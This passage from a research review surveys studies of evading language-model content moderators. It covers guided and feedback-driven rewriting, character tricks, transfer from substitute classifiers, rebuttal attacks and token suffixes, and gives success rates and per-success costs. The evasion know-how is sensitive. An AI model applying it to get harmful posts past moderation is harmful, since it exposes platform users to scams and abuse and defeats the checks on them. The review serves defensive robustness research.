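Bethany and colleagues also tried four older attacks that swap words or characters, guided by scores from a substitute classifier they had trained on political claims. These attacks fooled the three modern systems at most 3.9 percent of the time. The edits may have been too small. The substitute also judged claims without searching for evidence, so its scores may have been a poor guide to systems that do search.

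### Repeated tries and learning from feedback

The fixed-instruction attack is not the same as one plain rewrite, because it gets up to ten tries. If every try has the same independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 4.4 percent, at least one of ten tries succeeds 36 percent of the time, which is about the fixed-instruction rate against Verifact. An attacker whose single rewrites nearly always fail could therefore get a third of the claims through without learning anything from the failures. Some of these successes could be chance changes in the system's answer, like those in Lai's repeated DeepSeek runs.

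Some claims are easier to disguise than others. Bethany and colleagues' full attack reached 60 to 75 percent of its final success rate within the first four of ten tries. If every try had the same chance of success, that figure would be about 45 percent. Sultana and colleagues likewise found that different attacks often succeeded on the same items, and that the dynamic attack achieved notable success before any feedback.

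Revising the instructions, rather than only repeating tries with fixed ones, raised the success rate by about ten percentage points against ICL, five against Perplexity, four against Verifact and two against ClaimBuster (last two columns of the fact-checking table). In relative terms, success rose by half against ICL and by more than a third against Perplexity, the two systems that were hardest to fool with fixed instructions.

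### Feedback from models released in 2026

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested guided rewriting against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four Chinese models. It started with 5,002 Chinese posts that platform moderation had missed until users reported them. The posts covered advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam.

The attack develops one rewriting strategy for each group of 5 to 25 similar posts. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, applies the strategy, checks whether readers could still recognise the harm, and revises it over twelve rounds. The model receives the target classifier's verdict on each post and a short reason for it, which is more than most platforms would reveal.

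The seven models missed 32 to 43 percent of the original posts. After twelve rounds of rewriting, 73 to 89 percent of the posts passed and still counted as recognisably harmful. These figures include posts that the models had missed from the start. Even if all of those passed again, the evasion rate among the posts first caught must have been at least 57 percent for every model.

The attack also used tricks with Chinese characters, such as splitting them or replacing them with others that sound alike, so this isn't a test of rewording alone. The increase doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone either, because the original figures are for posts without any new rewriting. Jian and colleagues report that success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. They selected and scored each strategy on the same posts, so it might do worse on new ones.

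The automatic check for recognisable harm was weak. Human annotators reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator and found harmful intent in 84 percent of those the check had accepted and 77 percent of those it had rejected. Jian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as conservative.

In Jian and colleagues' tests, abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 63 percent, compared with 78 to 92 percent for the others. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, hate speech was among the easiest. The two studies used different languages and datasets, but scoring may also explain part of the difference. Jian and colleagues checked whether the harm was still recognisable, whereas a rewrite that replaces an insult with something polite can pass a general similarity check.

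The choice of rewriting model mattered far more than in Przybyła and colleagues' study. With Gemini as the target, the attack succeeded on 73 percent of posts when it ran on DeepSeek, 40 percent on Qwen3-32B and 12 percent on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, returned a warning or wrote a harmless version for 79 percent of the requests. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better tool for the attacker. (The model that checked the rewrites changed too, so the three rates aren't perfectly comparable.)

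Jian and colleagues also took rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 49 and 55 percent evaded detection. The same models missed 32 to 37 percent of the original posts, and 73 percent when attacked directly. Practising on a different moderator therefore achieved roughly 40 to 50 percent of the gain from attacking the target itself. This suggests that a good substitute helps, but that access to the target's own answers helps considerably more.

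### When feedback is worth its cost

On GPT-4o, Sultana and colleagues' static attack cost $0.015 per text and the dynamic one $0.070. On Llama-3-70B, the static attack took about 1.5 minutes of GPU time and the dynamic one about 7. Dividing the GPT-4o costs by the success rates gives a rough cost per success, which was lower for the static attack on all five datasets. For spam text messages, it was about 6 cents for the static attack and 14 cents for the dynamic one. For hate speech, it was under 2 cents and about 7 cents.

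Bethany and colleagues' attack cost 30 to 50 cents and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim. Against Perplexity, that works out to $1.50 to $2.50 per success. Failed attempts may matter more to many attackers than the money, because each one exposes another harmful text to the platform, which could block the account.

Only the bot experiments directly compare guided rewriting with one plain rewrite of the same texts. Guidance did not reliably help bots evade Llama-3-8B, but more bots evaded Gemma-7B when the rewriting was guided by a list of features or a classifier's feedback than with a plain request.

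The closest comparison in the other studies is between guided rewriting and repeated tries under a fixed instruction. Repeated tries were enough to evade ClaimBuster, and largely enough to get hate speech past GPT-4o if the attacker will accept a milder message. Diagnosing or learning from failures mattered more for getting spam text messages past GPT-4o, toxic comments past Llama-3-70B, and claims past ICL or Perplexity.

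A spammer with thousands of interchangeable messages can rewrite each one once, with little effort, and accept that many will fail. Feedback is more useful to someone who needs a particular advert or claim to get through.

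## Studies that compare weaker and stronger target models

If a platform switches to a better classifier and attackers keep rewriting as before, whether more or fewer harmful texts get through depends partly on what "better" means. The new model could be more accurate on the task, larger, or ranked higher on general benchmarks, which test areas like knowledge, mathematics and programming. These qualities often go together, but not always. In Orenstein and Birman's bot test, Llama-3-8B caught nearly every bot and Mistral-7B hardly any, although the two models were about the same size.

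Researchers can test weaker and stronger classifiers on the same rewritten texts, or they can run the same attack procedure against each classifier to find rewrites that classifier misses. Most studies that compare weaker and stronger targets take the second approach, so the altered texts differ from one target to the next.

### Four classifiers on four misinformation tasks

The original BODEGA study is the most systematic of these comparisons. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers. The smallest was a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network with about 1 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. The other three had already learned from large amounts of text before fine-tuning: BERT, and Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. (The paper lists BERT at 340 million parameters, but the base version it used has about 110 million.)

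In the targeted version of the test, the attacks worked only on misleading texts that the classifier had caught, which makes it a test of evasion. In each cell below, the first number is the classifier's F1 score on unaltered texts, and the second is the BODEGA score of the most successful targeted attack:

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
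| Propaganda | 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.44 |

The BiLSTM was the least accurate classifier and the easiest to fool on every task, so using a very weak classifier doesn't protect against attacks. Surprisingly, BERT resisted the best attack better than either Gemma model on three of the four tasks. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that platforms facing attackers may be better off with smaller models, but they leave the explanation to future research.

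Fact-checking is the clearest case of a more accurate classifier being easier to attack. Gemma-7B had a higher F1 score than BERT (0.97 versus 0.94), but the best attack also scored 27 percent higher against it (0.52 versus 0.41). That attack, BERT-ATTACK, swaps words in the text. It changed 62 percent of BERT's verdicts, 76 percent of Gemma-2B's and 80 percent of Gemma-7B's.

The result was the opposite for partisan news. When BERT-ATTACK targeted only articles correctly labelled "partisan", it changed 95 percent of BERT's verdicts but only 55 percent of Gemma-7B's, and it needed about three times as many queries for Gemma-7B. Some of this difference may come from a tendency in Gemma-7B to label articles partisan. When the attack could target any article, it changed 75 percent of Gemma-7B's verdicts, so the model's other verdicts must have been much easier to change than its correct "partisan"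 ones, which was not the case for BERT.

The other two tasks provide little evidence about the role of accuracy. On rumours, the larger model, Gemma-7B, was both less accurate than BERT and easier to fool. On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK changed 79 percent of BERT's verdicts and 78 percent of Gemma-7B's. The attack scored slightly higher against Gemma-7B because its edits stayed closer to the original text. Judging by the published rates, BERT had caught only about 75 propaganda sentences before the attack, so chance could easily produce differences of a few points.

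The table also shows only the best attack on each classifier. In 32 attack-by-attack comparisons of targeted scores, Gemma-7B had the higher score in 14, BERT in 16, and two were tied. The average was slightly lower for Gemma-7B, at 0.25 compared with 0.28. Even in fact-checking, five of the eight attacks did worse against Gemma-7B than against BERT. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed 27 percent of BERT's verdicts and only 3 percent of Gemma-7B's. The best attack matters most if attackers can try them all, but these results don't support a general claim that larger models are easier to fool.

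The fact-checking result may also be partly an artefact. SCPN, BERT-ATTACK and BAE did better against Gemma-7B than against BERT. SCPN is a paraphraser whose output barely resembles the original. BERT-ATTACK and BAE replace a word with one that a language model rates as likely in that position, which need not be a synonym. In one published example, a claim that a film dates from 1986 was changed to say 1987. If such an edit makes a false claim true, BODEGA counts a correct change of verdict as a successful attack. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a dictionary, did worse against Gemma-7B (0.24) than against BERT (0.31). This pattern would be expected if Gemma detected factual changes that BERT missed, but nobody relabelled the altered claims to check.

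The models differed in training method as well as size. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way, but to save computing power they adapted Gemma by training a small number of extra weights at reduced numerical precision.

Most importantly, only one of the eight attacks, SCPN, paraphrases the whole text. Six swap or insert words, and one changes characters. The later TREPAT experiments came closer to testing rewriting, because they submitted whole rewrites by a language model. On propaganda, these rewrites changed far more of Gemma-7B's verdicts than of BERT's. But the successful rewrites against Gemma-7B were also less similar to the originals, so the additional successes may largely be texts that had lost their message. The version of TREPAT that selected small edits changed 39 percent of each model's verdicts.

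### An attacker that practises on the target

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) tested the BiLSTM, BERT and Gemma-2B against XARELLO, an attacker that learns from experience. XARELLO first trains on up to 3,200 texts. It chooses from 20 possible replacements for each word, measures how each change it makes affects the classifier's probability, and trains a neural network to predict which changes will help most. It then stops learning and attacks new texts. This imitates an organisation that has posted on the same platform for a long time and has learned what gets past the classifier.

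Learning from earlier attempts let the attack succeed with far fewer queries. In fact-checking, XARELLO got nearly every false claim past all three classifiers, averaging 5 to 8 queries per claim. BERT-ATTACK needed 123 to 254 and succeeded less often.

The paper describes Gemma as surprisingly the most vulnerable of the three, but its own results put the BiLSTM first. These are the BODEGA scores for targeted attacks:

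| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Fact-checking | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Rumours | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Partisan news | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average without practice | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Gemma was easier to fool than BERT, as in most of the BODEGA tests. The last row shows that training XARELLO against the target model doesn't explain this difference. XARELLO already scored higher against Gemma before any such training, and the training raised its score by about 0.14 against both models.

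Much of the difference in the averages comes from partisan news, where XARELLO never learned to fool BERT. It could make only five changes per attempt during training, which is rarely enough for a whole article. BERT-ATTACK, which has no such limit, changed about 95 percent of the verdicts on news for all three classifiers. The low score of 0.25 for BERT on news is therefore probably due more to the attacker's training than to BERT itself.

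Przybyła and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small to fine-tune a network of Gemma's size, or that very large models may have a more fundamental weakness. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little evidence about fluent rewriting, because XARELLO often replaced parts of words and produced non-words such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically".

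### Changing size within one model family

BERT and Gemma differ in age, design and training data as well as size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) reduced these other differences by comparing models of different sizes from the same family. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, and fine-tuned each on 20,000 examples per task.

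Pythia was tested on six tasks. Two were ordinary tasks, detecting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Two more involved comparing a pair of chatbot conversations, in one task to pick the more helpful and in the other to pick the more harmless. The last two, checking whether two passwords matched and picking the longer of two words, were artificial. Qwen2.5 was tested on the first four.

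Clean accuracy varied little on some of these tasks. On spam, the smallest Pythia model was about 98 percent accurate, and the largest, with about 1,500 times as many parameters, was about 99 percent accurate. Clean accuracy therefore could not explain a large difference in robustness on that task.

The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text, chosen using the model's internal calculations to push the model towards the wrong answer. This requires the model's weights, which an outsider attacking a platform wouldn't have. Howe and colleagues also tried random tokens and BEAST, which adds 25 tokens without needing the weights. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

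On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Model size made no visible difference in the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and there was no clear trend for helpfulness. Results for the other attacks were similarly mixed.

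Larger Pythia models were often harder to fool, but not on every task. Howe and colleagues therefore conclude that size alone doesn't reliably make a model robust.

Size helped more consistently when the models trained on attacks. In each round of this procedure, known as adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more overall. A large model that started out more robust kept its advantage but didn't increase it.

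Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training on attack strings added at the end of a text, they kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90 percent of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably help models of any size.

These strings are gibberish added to an unchanged message. The results are easy to interpret because a spam message followed by ten random-looking tokens is still spam. But they are a poor guide to rewriting, because a model can learn to ignore gibberish without getting better at recognising a politely worded scam.

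### Arguments, persuasion and misleading examples

Some of the strongest evidence against larger models comes from attacks that argue with the classifier. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 as hate-speech moderators on two datasets, SBIC and IHC. The attack responds to the model's verdict with a rebuttal in the style of a human annotator and has the model judge the post again. These are the accuracies, in percent, before and after one of the paper's four attacks:

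| Dataset | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 64.8 → 42.6 | 74.5 → 24.3 | 78.8 → 19.6 |
| IHC | 59.4 → 44.6 | 69.0 → 16.9 | 71.4 → 12.6 |

Accuracy rose with model size before the attack but fell with model size afterwards. According to the paper, though, the smallest model's apparent robustness is misleading. After the attack on SBIC, it classified almost everything as hateful, so it correctly classified 80 percent of the hateful posts but only 5 percent of the normal ones.

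This problem is smaller in the comparison between the two larger models, where the more accurate one also lost more. But a rebuttal is closer to prompt injection than to content manipulation, because it argues with the classifier about its decision and leaves the hateful post unchanged. A model could be easily argued out of a decision and still be good at recognising hate in unfamiliar words.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested whether persuasive language raises the scores that 14 language models give as judges. It used 42 combinations of benchmark and persuasion technique for each model. Neither larger nor smaller models were reliably more resistant. GPT-4o's scores rose more than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini, but Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5 were also very vulnerable. The study measured changes in scores, and a higher score changes a label only if it crosses the operator's cut-off.

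*How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested open models of that time, including Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, and found that models with better results on general language tasks weren't always harder to manipulate. Larger models could be more vulnerable, while safety training helped. However, the attacks manipulated the examples in the prompt. In one test, an example showed a model judging an immoral act to be "not wrong", and the target then had to judge another act. On a platform, the operator writes those examples, so someone posting a scam couldn't use this attack.

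### Comparisons that used rewritten text

When researchers tested several classifiers on fluent rewrites, the stronger ones mostly did at least as well as the weaker ones. Afane and colleagues' phishing test gave every detector the same rewritten emails, so their results can be compared directly. Among the five language models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 caught the fewest emails before rewriting and had the largest drops afterwards. But all five caught at least 96 percent of the original emails, so they were nearly equal to begin with. GPT-4o's drop was only three emails smaller than GPT-3.5's, which is no evidence of a difference between them.

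A small classifier can also be the stronger one if it is better adapted to the task. In Wu and colleagues' tests of news rewritten in another outlet's style, fine-tuned RoBERTa started with higher scores than prompted GPT-3.5. Its scores fell less than GPT-3.5's on political and celebrity news, but more on satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Adaptation therefore helped only where the rewrite preserved the features RoBERTa had learned to use.

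The bot studies also provide some evidence that stronger detectors are harder to evade. In the 2024 study, the fine-tuned ChatGPT vote was the most accurate detector and lost the least accuracy. In the 2026 study, Llama was slightly more accurate than Gemma and harder to evade on most measures.

*RepreGuard* (2025) introduces a detector of machine-written text that uses a language model's internal representations, and reports that it was the most robust to paraphrasing of the detectors compared. This evaluation, by the detector's own developers, compares detection methods rather than more and less capable models.

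When GPT-4o did the rewriting in the experiments by Sultana and colleagues, the GPT-4o classifier was apparently no harder to evade than Llama-3-70B, despite GPT-4o's better general abilities. It may have been at a disadvantage because it was classifying text that the same model had rewritten.

The most accurate of Bethany and colleagues' four fact-checkers was the hardest to evade, and the least accurate was the easiest. But the more accurate of the other two was easier to evade than the less accurate one.

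In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian and colleagues compared seven target models from 2026, using the same rewriting model and starting posts for each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, missing about 73 percent of the rewritten posts, while the four Chinese models missed up to 89 percent.

This suggests that the three American models were somewhat harder to evade, even on Chinese posts, although the attack still got most posts past them. The comparison doesn't isolate capability, because the models also differ in their training and in what their developers taught them to treat as harmful. A model could catch more posts just because it reads the attack's disguised Chinese characters well.

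An experiment that isolated capability would use models from one family, the same fluent rewrites, and human checks that each text was still harmful. Each of the comparisons below lacks at least one of these:

| Study | Sense of "stronger" | Kind of attack | Direction of the effect | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przybyła and colleagues, BODEGA | More accurate, larger | Mostly word swaps | BERT harder to fool than BiLSTM; Gemma mixed compared with BERT | Some edits may change the correct label |
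| Przybyła and colleagues, XARELLO | Larger | Learned word swaps | Gemma easier to fool than BERT, harder than BiLSTM | Too little practice on long texts |
| Howe and colleagues | Larger | Added strings of tokens | Mixed; larger Pythia models often harder to fool | The message itself is not rewritten |
| *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* | More accurate, larger | Rebuttals of the verdict | Larger models easier to fool | Smallest model flags almost everything |
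| *Can You Trick the Grader?* | Larger | Persuasive language | Mixed | Measures scores, not labels |
| Mo and colleagues | Larger, higher on general benchmarks | Misleading examples in the prompt | Larger models sometimes easier to fool | Outsiders can't edit the prompt |
| Afane and colleagues | More accurate | Identical rewritten emails | Stronger models slightly harder to evade | Nearly equal before rewriting |
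| Wu and colleagues | Better adapted to the task | Rewriting in another outlet's style | Fine-tuned model lost less on two of three datasets | Real news was rewritten too |
| Feng and colleagues | More accurate | Rewriting and edited follow lists | Strongest detector lost least | Detectors use different information |
| Orenstein and Birman | More accurate | Rewritten tweets | Llama harder to evade on most measures | Small lead in accuracy; Llama flags more humans |
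| Sultana and colleagues | Higher on general benchmarks | Guided rewriting by GPT-4o | Little difference on four of five datasets | GPT-4o attacks itself |
| Bethany and colleagues | More accurate | Guided rewriting of claims | Mixed | Systems search for evidence differently |
| Jian and colleagues | Higher on general benchmarks | Guided rewriting and disguised characters | Three American models somewhat harder to evade | Models differ in training and moderation standards |

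## Why a stronger model might be easier to evade

In some of these comparisons, such as BODEGA's fact-checking test, the more accurate classifier was also easier to fool. The reason could be how researchers count successes, what the classifier relies on, how developers adapted it, or which model did the rewriting. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results, so experiments could tell them apart, but most of those experiments don't seem to have been run yet.

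### More correct verdicts to lose

A stronger classifier catches more posts, so rewriting can reverse more of its correct verdicts. The evasion rate accounts for this by measuring the share of caught posts that get through after rewriting, but the stronger classifier's catches include harder posts, which can bias the comparison. Suppose a weak classifier catches 60 of 100 scams, all of them obvious, and a stronger one catches the same 60 plus 30 subtle ones. Rewriting gets 12 of the obvious scams past each classifier, and 20 of the subtle ones past the stronger classifier. The evasion rate is 20 percent for the weak classifier and 36 percent for the stronger one, although they are equally robust on the scams that both caught. The stronger one also still catches 58 scams after rewriting, ten more than the weak one.

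If this were the whole explanation, the difference would disappear when researchers compared only posts that both classifiers had caught. That comparison requires verdicts on individual posts, and most of the studies publish only totals. This explanation also fails when a stronger classifier ends up catching fewer posts than a weaker one. In BODEGA's fact-checking test, the starting scores of BERT and Gemma-7B were too close to explain why BERT-ATTACK fooled Gemma-7B so much more often.

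### More weight on the text

A bot detector combines what it reads in an account's posts with what it reads in the metadata. In a simplified form,

suspicion = a × evidence from metadata + b × evidence from text.

If rewriting reduces the evidence in the text by some amount, the model's suspicion score falls by b times that amount, where b is the model's sensitivity to the evidence. A stronger language model might have a larger b because it detects more in the wording, and rewriting would then lower its score more.

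Feng and colleagues built separate versions of their detectors that read only metadata or only text. These are the accuracies on TwiBot-20, with no attack:

| Detector | Metadata only | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.551 | 0.491 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.766 | 0.566 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.692 |
| ChatGPT, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.767 |

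Prompted ChatGPT was 21.5 points more accurate than prompted Mistral when given metadata, but only 7.5 points more accurate when given text. The better prompted models were therefore better mainly at using metadata, which rewriting can't change. For this explanation to hold, they would have to be better mainly at using text. Giving Llama 2 the text as well as the metadata lowered its accuracy from 0.727 to 0.689.

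Fine-tuning, by contrast, raised accuracy from text by 20 points for both Mistral and ChatGPT, but accuracy from metadata by only 14 points for Mistral and 5 for ChatGPT. Fine-tuning may therefore do more than general capability to make a detector depend on text. But these accuracies measure how well each model does with one kind of evidence, not how it weighs the two when it has both. Feng and colleagues didn't separately attack the text-only and metadata-only versions.

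Text can also influence a verdict indirectly. Of the two fine-tuned ChatGPT detectors that read about connected accounts, one got them in random order and the other ranked by how similar their posts were to the target's. When Llama 2 rewrote the text with feedback from a classifier, accuracy fell by 2.2 points with the random order and by 7.9 points with the ranking. Rewriting probably changed the ranking too. (ChatGPT's rewrites caused no such difference.)

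A direct test would give a weaker and a stronger model the same bot's metadata with three different texts: the bot's own posts, a rewrite of them, and a real person's posts. If the stronger model's score varied more across the texts, that would show that it relies more on the text than the weaker model does. Orenstein and Birman didn't test a version with metadata alone, so their results can't show how much Llama or Gemma relied on the tweets.

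### Accuracy from fragile features

The most developed argument that accuracy and robustness can conflict comes from research on images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that they conflict in a simple artificial task. Every item belongs to one of two classes, and one strong feature indicates the right class 95 percent of the time. Many weak features are each only slightly more common in one class, but their average indicates the right class more than 99 percent of the time. The attacker can change every feature slightly, which is enough to reverse the average of the weak features but not the strong one.

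In phishing, the strong feature might be a request for a PIN, and the weak ones might be details of punctuation, greeting and tone. Once the attacker has changed the weak features, a scam looks exactly like one of the rare honest emails that ask for a PIN. A classifier can catch the scam only if it also flags the honest email. In the imaginary task there are 19 such scams for every such honest email (95 divided by 5), so each percentage point of error on unaltered items allows at most 19 points of accuracy on altered ones. In general,

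accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − accuracy before attack),

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 96 percent accurate before the attack can be at most 76 percent accurate under attack, and one that is 99 percent accurate can be at most 19 percent accurate. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is part of the task.

The limit applies only to accuracy beyond what the strong feature provides. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone is 95 percent accurate with or without an attack. If p were also 0.95 for bot detection, Llama's clean accuracy of 0.908 would be too low for the limit to matter. The theorem is therefore about the last few points of accuracy on a task, and doesn't imply that more capable models are generally more fragile.

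Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, investigated whether real image classifiers use fragile features. They write the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1 and treat a feature f as a number computed from the input x, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E means the average over all items. It is robust if this remains true when the attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every item:

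E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A fragile feature predicts the correct label on ordinary text but can fail when the text is rewritten to evade the classifier. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over fragile ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, so that an existing classifier assigned each photo to a different class. They then relabelled the photos with those classes, so that a person would see, for example, a dog labelled as a cat. A new classifier trained only on these photos was still 63.3 percent accurate on normal photos when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7 percent accurate when every photo of one class got the same wrong label. Guessing would be 10 percent accurate, and a classifier trained on the original data was 95.3 percent accurate. The tiny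 changes must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for classifying normal photos.

They also trained five network designs on the mislabelled photos. The designs that learned the most from these photos were also fooled most often by changes made to mislead the original classifier. Models that learn the same fragile features would therefore fail on the same altered inputs. This could explain why Jian and colleagues' text rewrites often got past moderators other than the one used for practice.

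Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that fragile features are the only cause of such errors. They describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) contests their interpretation by comparing models trained in several ways.

### From images to language

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) notes that text, unlike an image, consists of separate units, that its meaning restricts what an attacker can change, and that results depend heavily on how the model splits it into tokens. Even so, according to *The King is Naked* (2021), most language research adopted a narrow definition of robustness from work on images, which is resistance to minor changes. This definition does not cover evasion by rewriting the whole text.

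The definition of a fragile feature still works for text if the allowed changes are all rewrites that preserve the label. This allows many more changes than in the photos, so more features are fragile. Many of these fragile features, such as urgency or capital letters, are obvious to people, unlike the patterns in the photos. But the attacker also has to keep the text's purpose, which protects some features from being changed.

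The theorem's numbers can't be applied to a real moderation task, because nobody knows p for one. In Afane and colleagues' phishing test, GPT-4o caught nearly every email before rewriting and still caught 93 percent afterwards. If it made few false alarms, it did far better than would be possible in the imaginary task with p at 0.95. Either phishing emails have more reliable signs than the imaginary task does, or the rewrites left many of the weak signs in place.

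Evidence is also mixed on whether robustness reduces accuracy in language tasks. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that training on altered film reviews gradually lowered accuracy on unaltered ones, as Tsipras and colleagues would predict. But *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) improved both accuracy and robustness by introducing altered inputs earlier, during pre-training. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained models to ignore fragile features, which made them much more robust with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text in three datasets. All three studies predate ChatGPT, and their results may not hold for fluent rewrites.

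Studies of shortcuts, cues that predict the label in some data but fail elsewhere, bear more directly on capability. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) compared models on test sets where such cues still worked and on others where they predicted the wrong label. Performance dropped less for Llama models than for BERT. But the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was less robust than the 7-billion one to a style shortcut in Yelp reviews. Llama-3-8B was also less robust than Llama-2-7B to shortcuts based on an author's style. The paper suggests that better models may pick up subtler features, including misleading ones.

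More capable models can be more likely to rely on misleading cues in their prompts. In one test described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the examples in a prompt about bets all had correct answers, but they also shared a pattern that didn't hold for other bets. Small models answered almost at random, while larger ones picked up the pattern and were consistently wrong. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) likewise found larger models more likely to use shortcuts in their prompts, sometimes after seeing one only once. These studies don't show how often deployed moderators rely on such cues, because the operator of a moderation platform chooses the examples. They also tested models from 2024 or earlier.

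To test this with rewriting, researchers could train one copy of a model on original posts and another on versions in which harmful and legitimate posts have the same neutral style. If fragile cues cause the vulnerability, the second copy should be less accurate on the original posts but lose less accuracy after rewriting. Repeating the test with several model sizes would show whether larger models depend more on those cues.

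### How developers adapt the model

The same model may rely on different cues depending on whether developers prompt it, fine-tune it fully or use low-rank tuning, which trains only a small number of extra weights. Studies often change both the adaptation method and the model size, as BODEGA did with BERT and Gemma.

Fine-tuning can matter more than model size for accuracy on unaltered text. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B by training only a small share of its weights, and its five-way vote was 80.4 percent accurate. The vote of Llama 2, which had ten times as many parameters but was only prompted, was 66.1 percent accurate. They didn't attack the fine-tuned Mistral, so its robustness is unknown.

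Howe and colleagues provide indirect evidence on robustness. They found that larger Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned as classifiers were not consistently harder to attack. But when they tried to get the chat versions, which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply with them, each larger model was harder to attack than the one before. They attribute this to the safety training, since larger models learn more from each example of an attack. However, refusing a request is a different task from classifying a post, so the training may not be the only reason.

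A proper test would take several sizes of one model and adapt each by prompting, low-rank tuning and full fine-tuning, with the same labels and the same rewritten posts. If adaptation matters more than size, the drop in accuracy on the rewritten posts should vary more between methods than between sizes. The test would also need to compare versions with similar accuracy on the original posts, because a classifier that starts out more accurate has more room to drop.

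### The choice of rewriting model

A stronger target can seem easier to evade only because it also did the rewriting, as in most of Sultana and colleagues' tests. Orenstein and Birman avoided this problem by pairing every rewriting model with every target. The table shows the true-positive rates that remained for the two useful detectors:

| Kind of rewriting | Llama detecting: Llama's rewrites | Gemma's | Mistral's | Gemma detecting: Llama's rewrites | Gemma's | Mistral's |
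|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.677 | 0.851 | 0.783 | 0.309 | 0.446 | 0.264 |
| Few-shot | 0.926 | 0.968 | 0.847 | 0.534 | 0.349 | 0.194 |
| Feature-guided | 0.731 | 0.967 | 0.648 | 0.226 | 0.376 | 0.065 |
| Classifier-guided | 0.897 | 0.931 | 0.808 | 0.224 | 0.212 | 0.227 |

Mistral was the worst detector, but its rewrites reduced detection performance the most in six of the eight comparisons. Asking whether an attacker's model is more capable than the target therefore makes little sense without specifying the task. Llama's detection performance fell most on its own rewrites only in the zero-shot test.

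A model's familiarity with its own writing could make evasion harder or easier. The model may be more likely to label an account a bot if it recognises a post as machine-written, but more likely to label the account human if it simply favours the way the post is written.

Studies have found mixed results on whether language models can recognise their own text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models could tell their own text from that of others to some extent, and very well after fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models picked the answer they rated best, whoever had written it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models almost never identified their own text because they nearly always answered that they hadn't written it. The chat version of Llama-3-8B may be an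 exception. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that it recognised its own text in a variety of tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly.

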